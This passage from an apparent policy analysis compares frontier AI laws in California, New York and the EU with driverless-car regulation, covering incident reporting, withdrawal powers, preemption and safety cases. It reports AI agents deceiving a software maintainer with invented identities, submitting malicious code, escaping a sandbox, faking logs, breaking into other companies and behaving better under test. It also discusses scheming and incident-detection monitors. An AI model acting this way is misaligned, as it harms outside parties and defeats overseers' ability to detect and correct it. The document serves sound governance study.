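The final act is weaker than the version first passed, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The limits are now $1 million and $3 million. The final act also omits third-party audits and covers only frontier models developed or operated in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight.

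### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. All must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. With some exceptions for open-source models, they must also keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on their models.

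The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains the act's requirements in more detail. A company that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the code, a company sends the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, including its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The public gets summaries at most. In California, by contrast, anyone can read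 the framework, but no official has to assess it.

The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the code, a company has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

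The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, if the model is developed or operated in New York | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; most safety duties only above about 10²⁵ operations |
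| What they publish | A risk framework and a report on each model | The same | A summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
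| Who receives the report | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |

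### Can a regulator suspend a model?

Only the EU law gives a regulator the power to have a model withdrawn. The Commission can ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the company can be fined if it does not comply. The act does not list specific dangers that justify a withdrawal, whereas California's driving rules name an "imminent hazard". The act is more specific about when a company can be ordered to reduce a model's risks. An evaluation must first raise "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Commission does not appear to have had any model withdrawn so far.

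SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend a model. The attorney general can only sue for a penalty, although the act leaves other state laws in place, and a court might order a company to stop an activity under one of them. New York's act also relies on civil penalties. Two U.S. representatives have sponsored a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them called in August for Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to Forkast.

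| Law | Permission | Entry conditions | Reporting | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless cars | Separate permits for testing and deployment | Test miles, insurance and a safety case that the DMV accepts | Crashes, and monthly reports on failures, stopped cars and mileage | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
| Germany, driverless cars | Approval of the vehicle and of its operating area | Official tests, a safety concept and a technical supervisor | Mostly stored data that authorities can demand | The KBA can suspend or revoke the vehicle's permit |
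| California, SB 53 | None needed | None that an official checks; the company publishes its documents by the release date | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of internal risk | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | None needed | Much the same as California | Critical safety incidents | None |
| EU, general-purpose models | None needed | Notification of the most powerful models; documents for the AI Office under the code | Serious incidents | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

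The AI laws mostly lack the first and last of the four parts of an enabling statute. Unlike driverless car companies, which report to the agency that can revoke their permits, American AI developers have no permits.

### Would anyone have had to report the UK test?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

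In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour and published its account a week later. It found no resulting real-world harm.

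In its August account, AISI could not yet say when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced the company's own in-depth analysis of the incident.

None of the three laws appears to have required a report. AISI is not a developer, so any duty would have fallen on Anthropic.

**California.** Nobody stole model weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only one of SB 53's four kinds of incident that could apply. SB 53 covers a model deceiving its own developer, but this model deceived a software maintainer. The controls it got around belonged to GitHub, which hosted the project, not to Anthropic.

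OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, that summer during a safety evaluation, but the test setting would probably not have settled whether SB 53 covered the incident. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a hacking challenge isn't obviously one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a broader exclusion, for safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

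Officials have nevertheless read the law narrowly. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES deputy director said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In that attack, OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and faked parts of their activity logs, which comes much closer to deceiving the developer than anything in the UK test. If that attack did not require a report, the UK incident almost certainly didn't either.

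New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, the result would probably have been the same, because its amended definitions closely follow California's.

In the EU, a serious incident has to lead to actual harm, and AISI found none. The nearest fit is the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the attempt to insert software code failed. The incident might have been reportable if the maintainer had accepted the software code, and would have been if users' computers had then been seriously damaged, assuming the model was on the EU market. In California, it would have been reportable only if someone was injured or the losses passed $1 billion. By comparison, an American robotaxi company has to report a crash that does more than $1,000 of damage.

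The public knows about the UK test because AISI chose to publish it. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily and limited what outside investigators could examine. California's attorney general has since begun investigating the attack.

### Federal preemption

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so no federal safety standard for frontier models can displace the state ones. The White House has instead tried to limit state laws with a December 2025 executive order, which relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP.

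The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but its claim about agencies is too broad. A federal regulation can override state law if Congress authorized the agency to issue it.

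On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would block certain state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act would likely be among them, since both regulate how developers manage the risks of their models. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

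Congress does not appear to have enacted the draft or any other bar on state AI laws. Unless it does so before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again.

Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal incident reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state one. New York's new office will have a similar power, according to Davis Polk. SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Nevada and Texas similarly stopped their cities from setting conditions for driverless cars.

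## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

People who want lighter AI rules and people who want stricter ones both cite driverless cars. They draw opposite conclusions from the same fifteen years, partly because they disagree about what companies would have done without the laws.

### Thierer and Cummings

In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that Congress missed an opportunity when it did not pass two 2017 bills that would have set up a federal framework for automated vehicles and preempted some state rules. From 2018 to 2024, more than 278,000 people died on American roads. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths, but think earlier deployment would have saved many lives. They conclude that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". They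 count more than 1,500 pending AI proposals across the country and fear that conflicting state laws will delay useful tools. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

Citing the death toll exaggerates what the bills could have achieved. Driverless cars were so rare in those years that a fleet ten times as large would hardly have changed the total. In 2017 there was also no good evidence that the cars were safer. That evidence came later, largely from crash reports that NHTSA required. If results are to guide the rules, a law has to make companies report them, and Frazier and Thierer do not propose such a law.

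The worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable for AI in general but less so for frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Four measures for frontier developers appeared repeatedly in American and foreign legislation.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, argues that companies cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulation and clear standards stop them. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she describes a Cruise car that rear-ended an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected laser sensor data that showed the bus correctly.

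Cummings draws five lessons for AI from driverless cars. Human error moves from the driver to the programmer, failures are hard to predict, and AI systems make poor judgments under uncertainty. Models also need regular maintenance because the world changes. One fault can disrupt a larger system, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and blocked traffic together. She wants regulators to set operating boundaries and issue permits, but calls a ban or even a pause on AI irresponsible.

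Uber's conduct before the Tempe crash supports her claim about cutting corners. Waymo fits the claim less well, because it has a good crash record in Arizona, which demanded almost nothing of it. Some companies are evidently careful without much regulation, but a legislature can't know in advance which ones will be. She also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you, but that contrast is dated now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers.

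Frazier and Thierer's approach requires officials who can recognise good results, and Cummings's requires officials who can tell when a developer has cut corners. In 2012 Nevada's DMV admitted that it lacked the expertise to write technical standards, and AI regulators are in a similar position. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends starting with broad principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules as regulators learn. If regulators don't gain that expertise, developers will be left to judge whether they are following the principles.

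### Five candidate lessons

#### Choose measures tied to harm

Companies tend to improve whatever a regulator counts, so regulators should count things that are hard to improve without making the system safer. California switched from counting disengagements to counting events such as hard braking, which are closer to crashes. By the same reasoning, a regulator should not judge an AI developer mainly by its benchmark scores or the number of tests it runs.

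A legislature can take this too far, however, by counting only harm itself. In Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its accompanying recommendations for California, the institute points out that three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require harm to have occurred already. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would often have nothing to report. The institute wants four events to be reportable whether or not anyone suffers:

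- unauthorised access to unreleased weights, or their theft or alteration;
- a model getting around its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it.

A regulator that collects reports only of incidents that caused harm misses most of the chances to learn. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine American industries. It cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm.

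Deciding which near misses matter is difficult. An agent that edits a file it was told to leave alone and an agent that escapes onto the internet have both got around a control. If both count as near misses, a report of the serious one may get lost among thousands of trivial ones.

#### Keep reporting after release

Developers cannot test everything that users will ask of a model, just as Waymo could not test every road closure. California's disengagement reports stopped when commercial service began, a mistake that the frontier AI laws have mostly avoided.

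For AI, the larger gap may come before release. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The EU act clearly applies only to models on the EU market, so if that model had acted alone, OpenAI's duty to report would have been doubtful. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office.

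Companies should have to report from the time they start using a model internally. But a developer that publishes its weights can't see what other people do with their copies, so it could report only what someone tells it about them.

#### Define coverage by capability

Tesla kept its supervised cars out of California's testing rules by describing them as Level 2. If a law covered only models that their developers called "frontier", developers could avoid it in the same way, by choosing a different label. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead base coverage on the amount of computing used in training, which is harder to manipulate than a label.

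But the computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is otherwise favorable to the law, but warns that a fixed threshold can stop matching the capability it was meant to capture. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold will probably overtake today's best. Public data do not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was above the threshold.

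A direct test of capability has problems too, because the developer usually runs the test and may set the pass mark. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

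The Institute for Law & AI proposes attaching the duty to the developer instead. Once a company counted as a frontier developer, it would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models. This is probably the most workable rule for now, though it would not cover a newcomer that built an equally capable model with less computing power.

#### Punish omissions

A company will be tempted to leave out an embarrassing fact if it loses nothing by doing so. Cruise's incomplete crash reports led to fines and a criminal charge. Some evidence from data breaches also suggests that reporting duties change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even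 when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

However, penalties can discourage a company from looking for problems or writing them down. The Institute for Law & AI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Aviation's confidential reporting channel avoids the problem by separating learning about incidents from punishing them. NASA runs the channel and cannot discipline pilots. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to bring that separation into the EU's AI rules.

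Aviation's confidential reporting scheme may not work as well for AI. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a scheme modelled on it, and Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would be more willing to join. A sensible compromise would be to punish companies for concealing serious incidents but let their employees report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot fine anyone.

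Punishing an omission also requires a clear duty to report. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to, because the act's definition of a serious incident may cover only physical damage to property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

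#### Provide sanctions short of a ban

Partial restrictions let a regulator act early on a fault without shutting down a whole service, as California's DMV did with Waymo's freeway rides. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to cut its agents' internet access, limit a model to vetted customers, or keep it away from the company's own research code until the developer fixes a problem. The EU has this kind of power, but American states do not.

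Such limits are harder to define for AI than for cars. It is clear where a freeway begins, but the same request to find flaws in a program can come from its owner or from a thief. Compliance is also harder to check, because only the developer can see whether an internal agent still has internet access, whereas a police officer can see a Waymo on Highway 280.

### Misbehaviour per million tasks

Even if a company reports every incident it finds, the total means little without a measure of how much its system was used. For cars, that measure is miles driven, though it also matters where they were driven. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that incident data include both distances and driving environments. AI use has no agreed equivalent to miles. A conversation may last ten seconds or all day, and what counts as a whole task for one agent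 may be one of a hundred steps for another.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's agents complete ten million tasks a month, and the developer has to report each time an agent gets around a security control. Agents do this twice per million routine tasks, such as summarising documents, and 200 times per million difficult tasks, such as repairing a server with an administrator's password. The model stays the same for four months.

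| Month | Share of difficult tasks | Actual incidents | Share detected | Incidents reported | Reported rate per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 218 | 50% | 109 | 10.9 |
| February | 20% | 416 | 50% | 208 | 20.8 |
| March | 10% | 218 | 90% | 196 | 19.6 |
| April | 5% | 119 | 25% | 30 | 3.0 |

In February, customers give the agents harder work and the incident rate nearly doubles. The increase is real, but the model is no more likely to misbehave on any given task. In March, the work returns to normal and the developer installs a better monitor. The reported rate is 80 percent higher than in January only because the new monitor catches a larger share of incidents. In April, the developer cuts back its monitoring, takes on easier work and reports its lowest rate so far.

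The developer could also change what it counts as a task. If it split each job among ten agents and counted ten tasks, every rate in the table would fall by 90%.

Reporting each type of task separately would deal with the first problem. For the second, an outside auditor could plant known violations in the logs and count how many the monitor finds. In April the monitor would find about a quarter of them. The developer detected 25 incidents on difficult tasks that month, so the auditor could estimate that 100 had occurred. There were half a million difficult tasks, so the estimated rate would be 200 per million, which matches the true rate.

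The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the planted violations resemble real ones. They may well not be typical, since an auditor can only plant violations that someone has thought of. A model that deliberately hid its actions would be caught less often. Even if the planted cases were typical, a monitor that found 45 out of 50 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 78 to 97 percent.

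Looking harder for incidents has already raised one AI developer's count of them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. The review raised its count for those runs from zero to about 21 incidents per million, although the models' behaviour in them was the same.

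### Where the comparison fails

A car crash usually leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, so outsiders can check a company's account. San Francisco's officials learned what Cruise's car had done by watching a video, but nobody outside Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to examine those test runs. When an AI system gives a user dangerous advice or damages code, perhaps only the user and the developer can see the record, and neither may recognise the failure. For AI, even more than for cars, companies therefore need to keep logs and regulators need a right to inspect them.

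Another difference is that a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. By contrast, a permit can confine a car to certain streets, a company can recall its fleet, and a regulator can restrict a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Any effective check on a model with public weights therefore has to come before release. Checks before release are part of the car laws but are mostly missing from the AI laws.

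The most serious difference is in how well minor accidents predict rare catastrophes. People die in many of the same kinds of crash that injure others, so a fleet's injury record gives some indication of how often its cars will kill people. An AI-assisted biological attack may not be preceded by smaller accidents of the same kind. Loss of control is somewhat different, because an agent's escape from a test environment may be a small version of the feared event.

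*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a safety target, which is that a model should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the formula that RAND's researchers applied to cars, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to be 95 percent confident of meeting that target. No record of safe use could be that long, so the developer has to rely on an argument.

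### The first AI safety cases

Buhl and colleagues propose that developers make that argument in a safety case, as some car companies do, and that an independent reviewer check it before a board or regulator decides on release. The method is flexible enough to accommodate rapid changes in AI, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

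Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. A model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

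Six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's safety case for about one day a week each over three months, with little involvement from Google. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the case's clarity but finds that it never defined "severe harm". The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy the model.

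The reviewers' best objection is to the first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. This took access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed, but no exceptional stealth. The crash was an accident, and a scheming model would still have to get its change accepted, but the case shows that a single change can be enough to cause severe harm. The reviewers' other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss falls below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

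Anthropic has published a series of similar documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. An internal team and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. It also asked both sets of reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). This is a good way to handle trade secrets, because someone outside the company can check what it withholds from the public.

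METR's later reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also drew confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Such use can reveal common faults, but it is poor evidence about rare catastrophes or unnoticed sabotage.

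In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, and accepted it only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed how weak the report's evidence was.

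In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic complaint, that AI developers mostly write safety cases after they have built the model, and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft engine rests on decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of it. They warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", which exists only in documents and proved fatal in the Nimrod aircraft. Building the safety case during design, as they advise, would improve decisions about training data and safeguards. But it would not give as much assurance as it does for an engine, because nobody can yet design a large neural network's behaviour as precisely as an engine part.

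Outside review also remains voluntary. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not, as both Mowshowitz and The Next Web noted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google's framework, under which an internal governance body decides whether a safety case is adequate before deployment. California's DMV can refuse a permit to a robotaxi company whose safety case does not satisfy it. METR had no such power over Opus 4.6, which was already in public use when METR published its objections.
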